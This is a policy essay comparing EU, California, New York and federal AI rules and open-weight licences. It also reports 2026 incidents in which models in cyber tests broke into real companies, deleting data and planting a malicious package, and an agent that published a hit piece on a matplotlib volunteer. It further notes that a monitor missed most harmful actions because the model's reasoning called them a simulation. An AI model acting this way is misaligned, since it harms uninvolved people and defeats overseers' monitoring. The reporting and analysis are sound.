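The whaling test would need one change, because the treaty required a scientific purpose while the AI Act requires that purpose to be the sole one. Japan could sell whale meat without automatically losing its case, but a well-designed AI study might fail under Article 2(6) if the company also wanted a product from it. The judgment doesn't bind European courts, and none seems to have applied its test to the AI Act.

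The case also took a long time. Australia filed it in 2010, five years after the programme began, and waited almost four more for the judgment. Few AI systems stay in use that long. Japan cancelled JARPA II but started a redesigned programme the following year with a target of 333 minke whales, close to the roughly 330 whales a year that Yew and colleagues cite as an abuse of the exemption. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

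## California and New York: laws on large developers, with room for universities

The European research exemption depends on why somebody develops a system. California's and New York's laws on the most powerful AI models instead depend largely on how much computation a developer has used and how much money it takes in. New York also exempts universities that do academic research, but California doesn't.

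### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost at least $100 million in computation. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought damages from a developer whose carelessness led to such harm. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, legislators added the $100 million threshold because critics expected the bill to cover many models besides frontier ones as computation became cheaper.

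The cost test would have exempted larger models as computing prices fell. Suppose 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million in 2024 and the price then dropped by 90%. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁶ operations, nine times the computation threshold, for $90 million and stay outside the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected, among other things, that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, used for critical decisions or used with sensitive data (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He wrote that it would have applied strict standards to the most basic functions "so long as a large system deploys it". This is an argument for rules based on how AI is used, like the EU's list of high-risk tasks.

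He also objected that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Application rules can miss such models too, so this objection is a reason to measure capability better. Neither objection concerns the user's motive, so the veto doesn't support a purpose rule.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold and still takes no account of where anyone deploys the model. The main difference is that SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information, without SB 1047's liability for failing to take care. That partly addresses his complaint about strict standards for basic functions, but his point about small models applies equally to SB 53. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic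 risks in future and may need further legislation.

### What the two laws require

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a requirement that computing costs exceed $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes, and in March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced much of the text with California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports.

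The main definitions are now almost identical. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by its developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The $500 million figure came out of political bargaining. To address opponents' concerns, legislators raised it from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

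| Duty | Who has it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a short report when releasing a model | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Large developers | Yes | Yes |
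| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| Register, disclose owners and help pay for the regulator | Large developers | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the duties above, except registration | Large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Both states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

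Both acts let the attorney general collect penalties only from large developers, even though a smaller company that hides an incident also breaks the law. In California, a smaller company's safety staff can still sue if the company punishes them for reporting a serious danger.

Both states' laws explicitly cover a large developer's internal use of its models, which the EU's AI Act leaves unsettled. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model seems to have no duties in either state. To count as a frontier developer, the hobbyist would have to use, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations themselves, and fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of that.

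Purpose has a small role in both laws. The release report must list the model's intended uses, but those uses don't change the developer's duties. A developer also doesn't have to publish the report when it gives a model to outsiders "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it, so it can send an unreleased model to an independent tester. A company could abuse this clause by giving the model to a thousand customers and calling it an evaluation, but it would gain little, because it would still have to report incidents and, if it is large, assess the risks of internal use.

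### New York's university exemption

Section 1426 of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York state", but only "to the extent such colleges and universities are engaging in academic research" on AI models.

This combines a rule about the institution with a rule about its purpose. Accreditation is easy to check, but academic research is harder to identify because the act doesn't define it. The office that administers the act can issue regulations and could use them to define the term.

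The words "to the extent" make this exemption more flexible than the EU's, which requires research to be the sole purpose. If a New York university studies a model and also sells access to hospitals, it can keep the exemption for the study and lose it for the sales. This works when the university can separate its activities, but a single training run can serve both a research project and a product.

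The exemption also doesn't cover independent research institutes, or a university in Massachusetts that releases a model in New York. Public universities may not need it, because New York's act applies to a "person", which covers individuals, companies and other non-governmental organisations. So the exemption probably matters most to private universities in New York, such as Columbia and Cornell.

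The legislature also exempted Empire AI, a consortium through which New York universities share computers for AI research. This exemption isn't limited to research, so it apparently applies no matter what Empire AI does with a model.

California took a different approach to helping universities. SB 53 would give academics access to computers but does not exempt them from the law. It provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would be part of the University of California if possible. The work depends on the legislature funding it.

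### The same training run by four developers

Suppose four developers each train an identical general-purpose model in 2027, using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and release it in both states. The first is a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. The second is a start-up with $2 billion from investors and $30 million in sales. The third is a private New York university with $6 billion in revenue, mostly from its hospitals, tuition and grants. The fourth is a similar university, but the first company pays for its training run.

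| Who trains the model | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Large company | All the duties, with penalties | All the duties, with penalties |
| Start-up | Basic duties, without state penalties | Basic duties, without state penalties |
| University | Apparently all the duties, with penalties | Exempt for academic research |
| University paid by the company | The university as above, and perhaps the company too | The university exempt for academic research, and the company perhaps covered |

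As the third row shows, a university with a large hospital can have heavier duties than a start-up that does nothing but build AI, because California counts gross revenue from any source. The definition of a large frontier developer has no exception for non-profit institutions, though the university could argue that the legislature had companies in mind, since one of its findings refers to sparing "smaller companies behind the frontier".

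If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, this run would cost $200 million, so a real university would probably need a sponsor. The fourth row is therefore more realistic than the third, but it is also the least certain.

The sponsor's duties depend on whether it "initiated the training" and used the necessary computation. The company may well count as a large frontier developer if it ordered the run and supplied its own chips, but probably doesn't if it gave the university an unrestricted grant. A regulator could answer most of this from the contract, the computing bills and the email that started the project, without deciding whether the professors were really doing science.

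New York has a larger gap if the company buys the finished model without paying for anything in advance. Read literally, the act may then leave nobody with a developer's duties, because the university was exempt when it trained the model and the company never trained it. This could be true even when the company starts selling access to millions of people. If the company trained the model further, lawyers could argue about whether the university's computation counted towards the company's total.

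All four models can do the same things, so these legal differences don't reflect how dangerous the models themselves are. The large company may be able to cause more harm because it has more customers, but that difference could disappear if all four developers release their models' weights.

### The case for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan published their argument for entity-based rules in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53. They think the law should apply to the companies developing the most advanced AI, because many dangers come from what a company does rather than from a property of any one model. For example, a company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to properly vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems.

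Models can also be more dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable when tested separately, but together they could help someone make a weapon.

They compare AI companies with banks. Regulators supervise a whole bank because a failure in its procedures can quickly make a safe financial product dangerous. AI developers similarly keep changing their models and the software around them. A drug, by contrast, doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve each drug separately.

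Supervising the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Those arguments can still arise in California and New York, where developers must publish a report for each new frontier model or "substantially modified version". Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report on all their models at regular intervals, and before any major decision likely to add substantial capabilities or risks.

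The two state laws are hybrids of model-based and company-based regulation. A model's training computation determines who is a frontier developer, but much of a large developer's plan concerns the company, including its security, internal governance and response to incidents. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered a similar design a sensible intermediate step. Their sample test, $1 billion a year spent on advanced AI research and development, would have an important advantage over a revenue test. It would cover the start-up in the example if the company spent most of its $2 billion in a year, whereas a revenue test treats the start-up as small until its sales reach the threshold. It would also exclude the university, whose hospital income is unrelated to AI.

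### Restructuring and cheaper training

A company might try to avoid an entity-based rule by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law. Only five to ten American firms develop frontier models, so an attempt would be fairly obvious.

California and New York add up the revenues of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a technology company with $20 billion in revenue gains nothing by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary. It might do better to finance an independent start-up, supply the chips and take a large minority stake without control. Only the start-up's revenue would then count, though the technology company might still be a frontier developer if it had initiated the training.

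Even this trick saves little now, because the main additional duties are to write plans and reports, and both legislatures found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The incentive to use it would be much stronger if large developers needed a licence or had to pay for expensive audits.

A more serious objection is that cheaper training may let small developers build models capable of helping with biological weapons, and a law on the largest companies would not cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They write that strict limits on possessing powerful models might be necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would at least invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and would still want special rules for the largest developers.

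According to National Law Review, New York's original text also covered smaller models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The amended definition has no such provision, so a distilled model is covered only if it passes the 10²⁶ threshold itself.

California has at least set up a way to reconsider the thresholds. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, considering whether developers can know in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. But the department can only advise. Legislators dropped a proposal to let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, so changing it could require negotiating another bill.

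### Is a revenue test a purpose rule in disguise?

Like a high compute threshold, a revenue test spares most of the hobbyists and research groups that a purpose rule would protect, but it depends on the developer's revenue in the previous year, not on why the developer trains a model. A company with $20 billion in revenue that trains a frontier model purely out of scientific curiosity therefore has all the duties of a large developer, while a start-up that cares only about profit has lighter duties.

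The revenue test mostly measures a company's ability to pay for compliance. That makes it a reasonable way to decide who must write long reports, but a poor way to decide whose model is dangerous. The test is practical because accountants can check revenue, and companies already have to keep accounts for investors and tax authorities. A false figure in those accounts would cause a company much more trouble than the AI law does.

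### The federal position in late 2026

The federal government has no comparable statute but has intervened in other ways. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which affected customers regardless of what they used the models for. The models returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

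President Trump also wants to override state laws. An earlier executive order directs federal agencies to challenge those that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as possible prime targets.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act in June. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that it could displace three state laws on frontier developers.

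In July the two introduced part of the plan separately as the FRONTIER Act. The bill uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as the state laws, and its duties increase with the size of the developer (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The maximum penalty is much higher, at $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A large developer that failed to publish its plan for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if the court treated the delay as one violation. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a developer's activities in an emergency.

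The FRONTIER Act would stop states from creating new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to the summary site PolicyRisk. The federal government would thus take over the rules based on computation and company size. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, with rules based on the application or even the purpose of use.

Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would give AI companies a duty of care, much as SB 1047 would have, and override state AI laws. In the House, 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none had reached the floor by 17 September. Congress doesn't appear to have overridden the state laws since then,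 so New York's is still due to take effect on 1 January.

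## Harm from research tests and hobby agents in 2026

Lighter duties for researchers and hobbyists are easiest to defend if what they do causes less harm. In 2026 several developers' models broke into real organisations' computer systems during safety tests, and an anonymous individual's AI agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions, such as editing files or posting online, with little supervision. Neither the testers nor the individual appears to have intended harm.

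### Safety tests that reached real companies

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help with cyberattacks. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. The target is fictional, and the computers usually have no internet connection.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and reported three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It added a fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The testing firm Irregular had built all the exercises involved. The instructions told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration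 error had left the connection open.

In the most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained passwords and other credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted some records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real. In the fourth case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it could not abort its task.

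Similar cases involved models from Meta and Google. A Meta spokesperson confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, according to a CNN story carried by ABC7 San Francisco, *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that an error by Meta's testing partner had given the model internet access. In May, Google's Gemini models entered three companies' servers during a test by Irregular. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) says they reportedly took no information.

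The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

| Whose model | How it got online | Known effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It exploited an unknown software flaw | Access to Hugging Face's live systems | OpenAI announced it |
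| Anthropic, four incidents | Configuration error | Access to several organisations' systems, with some data copied or deleted | Anthropic searched its records |
| Anthropic, in a UK government test | Testers gave it access | Unauthorised actions on the internet | The institute reported it |
| Meta | Testing partner's error | Access to one company's systems | Meta confirmed it |
| Google | Faulty test set-up | Access to three companies' servers | The Wall Street Journal reported it four months later |

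Victims could not be relied on to report incidents. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### Why a safety test can be riskier than a product

These tests were meant to find out how dangerous a model is before the public gets it, which is about as good a purpose as an AI project can have. But much of the risk came from that purpose. The testers told the models to attack something, and ran them without the filters that block cyberattacks in released products because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. Anthropic says the filters on its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it examined closely, so a paying customer who asked for the same attacks would probably have been blocked.

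Research uses carried more risk in these cases, although a research exemption assumes they carry less. Their purpose wasn't the direct cause, because a test without filters is reasonably safe in a sealed environment, and a commercial product without filters would be dangerous on the open internet. A regulator could require a sealed environment whenever anyone runs a highly capable model with its safeguards off, whatever the purpose. Anthropic has adopted a private version of this rule for outside testers, who must meet its requirements before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

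Anthropic changed its mind about how much the models were at fault. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models appeared to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation as too generous. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as a real company but attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently.

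The researchers also checked which of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. One monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning described everything as a simulation and the monitor treated that as a valid excuse. When the researchers removed the reasoning and ran the monitor on the rest of the record, it flagged about half. Another system would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions, possibly because they looked like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, which its instructions allowed. The cyberattack filters, which don't make that allowance, flagged more than 40% of the steps in every run.

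An official who accepts a declared purpose could make the same mistake as the first monitor. The stricter filters would stop legitimate security tests along with the dangerous ones, so Anthropic doesn't use them in its tests.

Capability doesn't fully predict harm either. Anthropic built a simulated version of the faulty exercise and gave it to eight models, keeping the purpose and task the same. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of its runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. The exact figures depend on the simulation's design, and models may behave differently when they correctly identify the exercise as simulated. Still, a test of capability alone would miss the large drop between Mythos 5 and its successor, though capability does limit how much damage a harm-prone model can do.

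It is unclear how the European research exemptions would apply to such a case. The exemption for work before release doesn't cover real-world testing, but of the testers, only the British institute had planned any. California's duty to report critical safety incidents probably didn't apply, because it covers a loss of control over a model only if somebody is killed or injured. The public learned of most of these incidents because the companies chose to disclose them.

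### The agent that attacked a matplotlib volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Matplotlib had recently started requiring every contribution to have a human who can take responsibility for it, according to *The bot that bit back* (2026), an analysis from the Berlin research institute HIIG. Nobody had come forward as Rathbun's human contact.

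The agent researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of bias and of keeping others out to protect his position. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools such as email and a web browser and lets it pursue a goal for days. According to activity records that Shambaugh published on his blog, the agent published the post eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work.

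The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh reproduces their statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared, and usually answered the agent's questions with a few words such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's instructions were to have strong opinions and not back down, but also not to be unpleasant to people. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why.

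Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. He was the target of the attack, but he sets out the evidence for each possibility in detail. Somebody created a Rathbun cryptocurrency within a couple of hours of the story spreading, so a person could have profited from the publicity. Shambaugh thinks the coin's creators were probably opportunists with no connection to the attack.

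A purpose rule would have trouble classifying even the innocent version of this story. The operator apparently worked alone and without pay, which suggests a hobby, but also described an experiment, which suggests research. The agent was also doing unpaid work for a project that many businesses rely on. Academic researchers run OpenClaw agents too, as Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes. A university would normally require an ethics review before its staff experimented on strangers, so the same project can have fewer checks when a hobbyist runs it.

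The rules that did apply took no account of motive.

| Rule | What it required | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib's policy | A responsible human behind each contribution | It kept the code out but couldn't prevent a post elsewhere |
| GitHub's terms of service | A human owner who answers for an automated account | The owner doesn't have to give a real name |
| Defamation law | Liability for false statements that damage a reputation | The victim has to find the speaker and prove fault |

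GitHub, the website where matplotlib's programmers share their code, makes the owner of an automated account "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions", but it requires only a valid email address from most people who open a free account. American defamation law similarly presumes an identifiable human speaker, as Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* explains. Operators who never read the post could also dispute that they were at fault. The law firm Bennett Jones warns in *When AI Speaks for Itself* that agents which publish harmful posts may expose the people responsible for them to legal risk, but somebody has to identify those people first.

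The EU AI Act might not have helped even if the operator lived in Europe. Its personal-use exemption could apply, although publishing an attack on a stranger is hard to describe as purely personal. HIIG suggests that the Act's duties for general-purpose models might reach such cases. That seems doubtful because OpenClaw is software built around other companies' models. Rathbun's operator switched between several of them, so no single provider could see everything the agent was doing.

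Shambaugh wants laws that make operators liable and let victims trace an agent to its owner (The Shamblog). This would resemble Remote ID for drones, which lets only the authorities look up names. Lawmakers could copy that safeguard, because a public register of everyone who runs an agent would expose the many programmers who have good reasons to stay anonymous, all to deal with a few bad cases. But someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer could ignore a register, just as some drone owners apparently ignore Remote ID.

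### Harm rates by purpose

Most research and hobby use causes no reported harm, and these incidents don't show that it is more dangerous than business use. Of the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's first search, six led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500, and four of the six were repeats of the same exercise. The cases also aren't independent, because Irregular was involved in all four of Anthropic's and in Google's.

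Commercial systems reach far more people than research tests or hobby agents do. Rathbun attacked one person, while users of Grok, a commercial chatbot, harmed many by making nude images. But most of those users were private individuals acting for their own reasons, so it isn't obvious whether the harm was commercial or personal. Rathbun is also hard to classify, because its operator apparently used commercial models for a hobby. So are Anthropic's safety tests, because the company also intends to sell the models it tests.

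No major incident database appears to record the operator's purpose in a way that would allow harms to be compared by purpose. The AI Incident Database's entry on the matplotlib case, *Incident 1373*, lists the alleged developers, deployers, victims and systems, but has no field for the operator's purpose. A Georgetown University classification scheme, used for some entries, records whether an event was a test and whether a producer or a user ran it. This separates tests from ordinary use but not hobbies from businesses.

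Databases also differ in what they count as an incident. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025) classes a security flaw in Gemini, which a researcher had demonstrated, as an incident because it could harm users. If an analyst labelled that entry "research" when adding up harm, researchers would look more dangerous, even though the flaw was in a commercial product.

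As with drones, a fair comparison would need the hours of use for each purpose, the number of incidents, and the share of those incidents that become public. Suppose hobbyists run agents for 10 million hours a year and one harmful incident becomes public, while businesses run them for a billion hours and 200 incidents do. The reported rates are 0.1 and 0.2 per million hours, so hobbyists look twice as safe. But if half of business incidents become public and only a tenth of hobby ones do, the true rates are 0.4 for businesses and 1.0 for hobbyists. Businesses would still cause 40 times as many incidents in total.

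These numbers are invented, but the difference in reporting is real. After the first break-ins came to light, Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. No one does anything similar for hobbyists, so a hobbyist's agent that quietly breaks into a small company's website may never appear in any database.

The comparison should also match the models, tools and safeguards. Otherwise, harm that came from switching off the filters might look like harm from research. It should also account for severity, because an insulting blog post and a stolen customer database each count as one incident.

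Even with good records, measuring rare events takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that hobbyists have a lower break-in rate than Anthropic's one in 23,500, researchers would have to examine about 70,500 comparable hobby runs and find no break-ins. AI companies could sample their customers' activity by account type, but they would need strong privacy protections. Account type is also only a rough guide to purpose, because many people use one account for both work and play. Models that people download and run themselves may have no central records to sample.

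## Open-weight models: limits on purpose in licences and law

Every request to a hosted model such as ChatGPT passes through computers that the developer or a business partner controls. Users can instead download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer may know that somebody downloaded the model, but not how they use it.

In October 2026, Meta released an open-weight model for programming and other long tasks. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it can run on two desktop Macs with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. The owner could disconnect both from the internet and keep using the model for as long as the machines last.

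| What the developer may want to do | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| See what people ask for | Possible, within privacy limits | Impossible |
| Notice that a hobbyist has started working for clients | Sometimes possible, from requests or bills | Impossible unless the work becomes public |
| Stop one user | Close the account | Demand deletion, without being able to check |
| Correct a dangerous fault | Change the model for everyone | Publish a new version that users can ignore |
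| Block certain requests | Add a filter | Train the model to refuse, which users can undo |

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies because the hardware is expensive. A host can see users' requests even if the developer can't, so a law could give hosts some of a developer's duties. But a user who wants to hide what they are doing can avoid hosts by running the model on a computer they buy or rent.

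A change of purpose is especially hard to notice. The hobbyist who writes adventure games can start selling them without downloading, registering or reporting anything. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, hope that watermarks in a model's output, or "fingerprints" that identify the model, will eventually help developers trace their models. These tools might show that a game contains text from a particular model, but not whether the author was being paid.

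### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced that it was releasing its first LLaMA model under a non-commercial licence for research. It would consider applications for access individually from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories (Meta, 2023).

A week later somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that the files spread quickly as torrents, which users share by passing pieces directly to one another. Meta had no central server to shut down. The company acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process but defended its release strategy.

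On 20 March a contractor for Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub about a project that helped people download LLaMA. GitHub applied the notice to the project and its copies, 403 repositories in all. This made the model slightly harder to find, but it didn't affect anyone who already had the files. By then a free program called llama.cpp could run the smallest version on an ordinary laptop.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now in the worst position of all, still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". The licence stopped start-ups that respected it from building products on the model, but it didn't stop spammers who ignored it, so it mostly restricted people who were unlikely to cause trouble.

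In June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how it had vetted the researchers and what it had done to prevent a leak, which they thought it should have expected. Their examples of actual misuse were mild. Somebody had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had withdrawn a chatbot built on it, partly because it gave wrong answers. The leak is good evidence that Meta couldn't keep the model among researchers, but not that the model did much harm outside their laboratories.

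Meta dropped the research-only rule in July 2023, when it released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most businesses to use it.

### What licences try to forbid

The best-known AI licences that forbid certain uses are Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. McDuff and colleagues run a website that generates these licences. Every licence from the site contains ten standard prohibitions, including bans on deceiving people, breaking the law and spreading malware, and the developer can choose from 15 more. An earlier study, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), examined 77 clauses from seven AI licences and found that nearly all the licences restricted discrimination, disinformation and illegal acts.

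These clauses mostly restrict acts and tasks, so they apply equally to hobbyists and companies. Many also forbid acts that are already crimes, and the threat of losing a software licence is unlikely to deter a fraudster who is willing to risk prison.

But the site also offers a ResearchRAIL version, which allows only research, so it is a purpose rule. It was the most popular choice among the 308 licences that people generated between March 2024 and May 2025. In a separate count of nearly 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face, McDuff and colleagues found that 12.1% had licences that forbid certain uses, including Meta's and Google's licences, while 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence.

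Other developers restrict commercial use. IntuitionLabs (2026) surveyed open-weight licences and reports that some Mistral models can't be supplied in a commercial activity without a separate licence from Mistral, however small the customer is. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the image-generator developer Stability AI requires people to register if they do research for a commercial purpose. Somebody therefore has to decide when research has become commercial, as the FCC does with experimental radio licences.

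Meta's later Llama licences combine purpose-based and entity-based rules. The acceptable-use policy lists forbidden uses, including military ones. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), a company also needs Meta's permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. This entity-based rule is aimed at a handful of Meta's largest competitors. Only that month's count matters, so a start-up that reaches 700 million users later can keep using that version.

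The policy for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, added a restriction based on location, and Llama 4 kept it. According to the copy of the Llama 4 policy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of licences, people who live in the European Union and companies based there have no rights to the versions that handle images, though they may use products that contain those versions. Meta has published guidance on less clear cases, such as whether the restriction covers somebody who lives in the EU but works for a company elsewhere.

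| Licence | Main limit | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| First LLaMA, 2023 | Non-commercial research by approved people | Purpose |
| ResearchRAIL | Research only, with forbidden uses | Purpose, plus acts and tasks |
| OpenRAIL | Forbidden uses | Acts and tasks |
| Mistral's restricted licence | No commercial supply without permission | Purpose |
| Llama 2 and later | Forbidden uses, and permission for the largest companies | Acts and tasks, plus company size |
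| MIT and Apache 2.0 | Keep the licence and copyright notices | None of these |

Limits on commercial use often protect the developer's income more than the public. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The much larger Muse Spark Open has its own licence with "limited commercial terms", which lets many developers use it for free. If Meta's only concern had been misuse, it would have had little reason to restrict businesses in particular, because a company with customers and a registered address is usually easier to hold responsible than an anonymous hobbyist.

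### How licence terms disappear

Models on Hugging Face often end up in software that other people publish on GitHub. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, investigated what happened to the licence terms along the way. They collected details of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, then searched GitHub for software that used any of 9,112 popular models. Their program checked that the code loaded the model and didn't just mention its name, which left 136,375 projects using 6,999 models.

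Of the 362,424 classifiable links between a model and a project, 128,568, or 35.5%, broke the study's rules on licence compatibility. In 84.9% of these conflicts, a model with a special AI licence appeared in software under a permissive licence such as MIT. Only 0.4% of projects kept the AI licence category, and 6.7% kept a non-commercial one. Someone who found such a project could easily assume that the model was free for any use.

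The figure of 35.5% depends heavily on how the researchers defined a conflict. The rate was 1.1% under compatibility rules from an earlier study and 3.2% under the European Commission's. Jewitt and colleagues reasonably object that those older rules leave out the special terms in AI licences. But their own rate would also fall to about 5.3% without the cases where a permissive licence replaced an AI licence.

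A missing licence term also doesn't mean that anyone has used the model in a forbidden way. A programmer can put her own code under the MIT licence and have it fetch a model from Hugging Face, where the original terms still appear. She may not have broken those terms, and her users may never do anything that the licence forbids. The study shows that notice of the restrictions gets lost, but not how many people would have obeyed them. It also covers only public software, and a company that secretly uses a research-only model will probably keep its code private.

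*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced the ancestry of about two million models on Hugging Face and found that licences tended to shift from restrictive to permissive as people built new models from existing ones. The researchers suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

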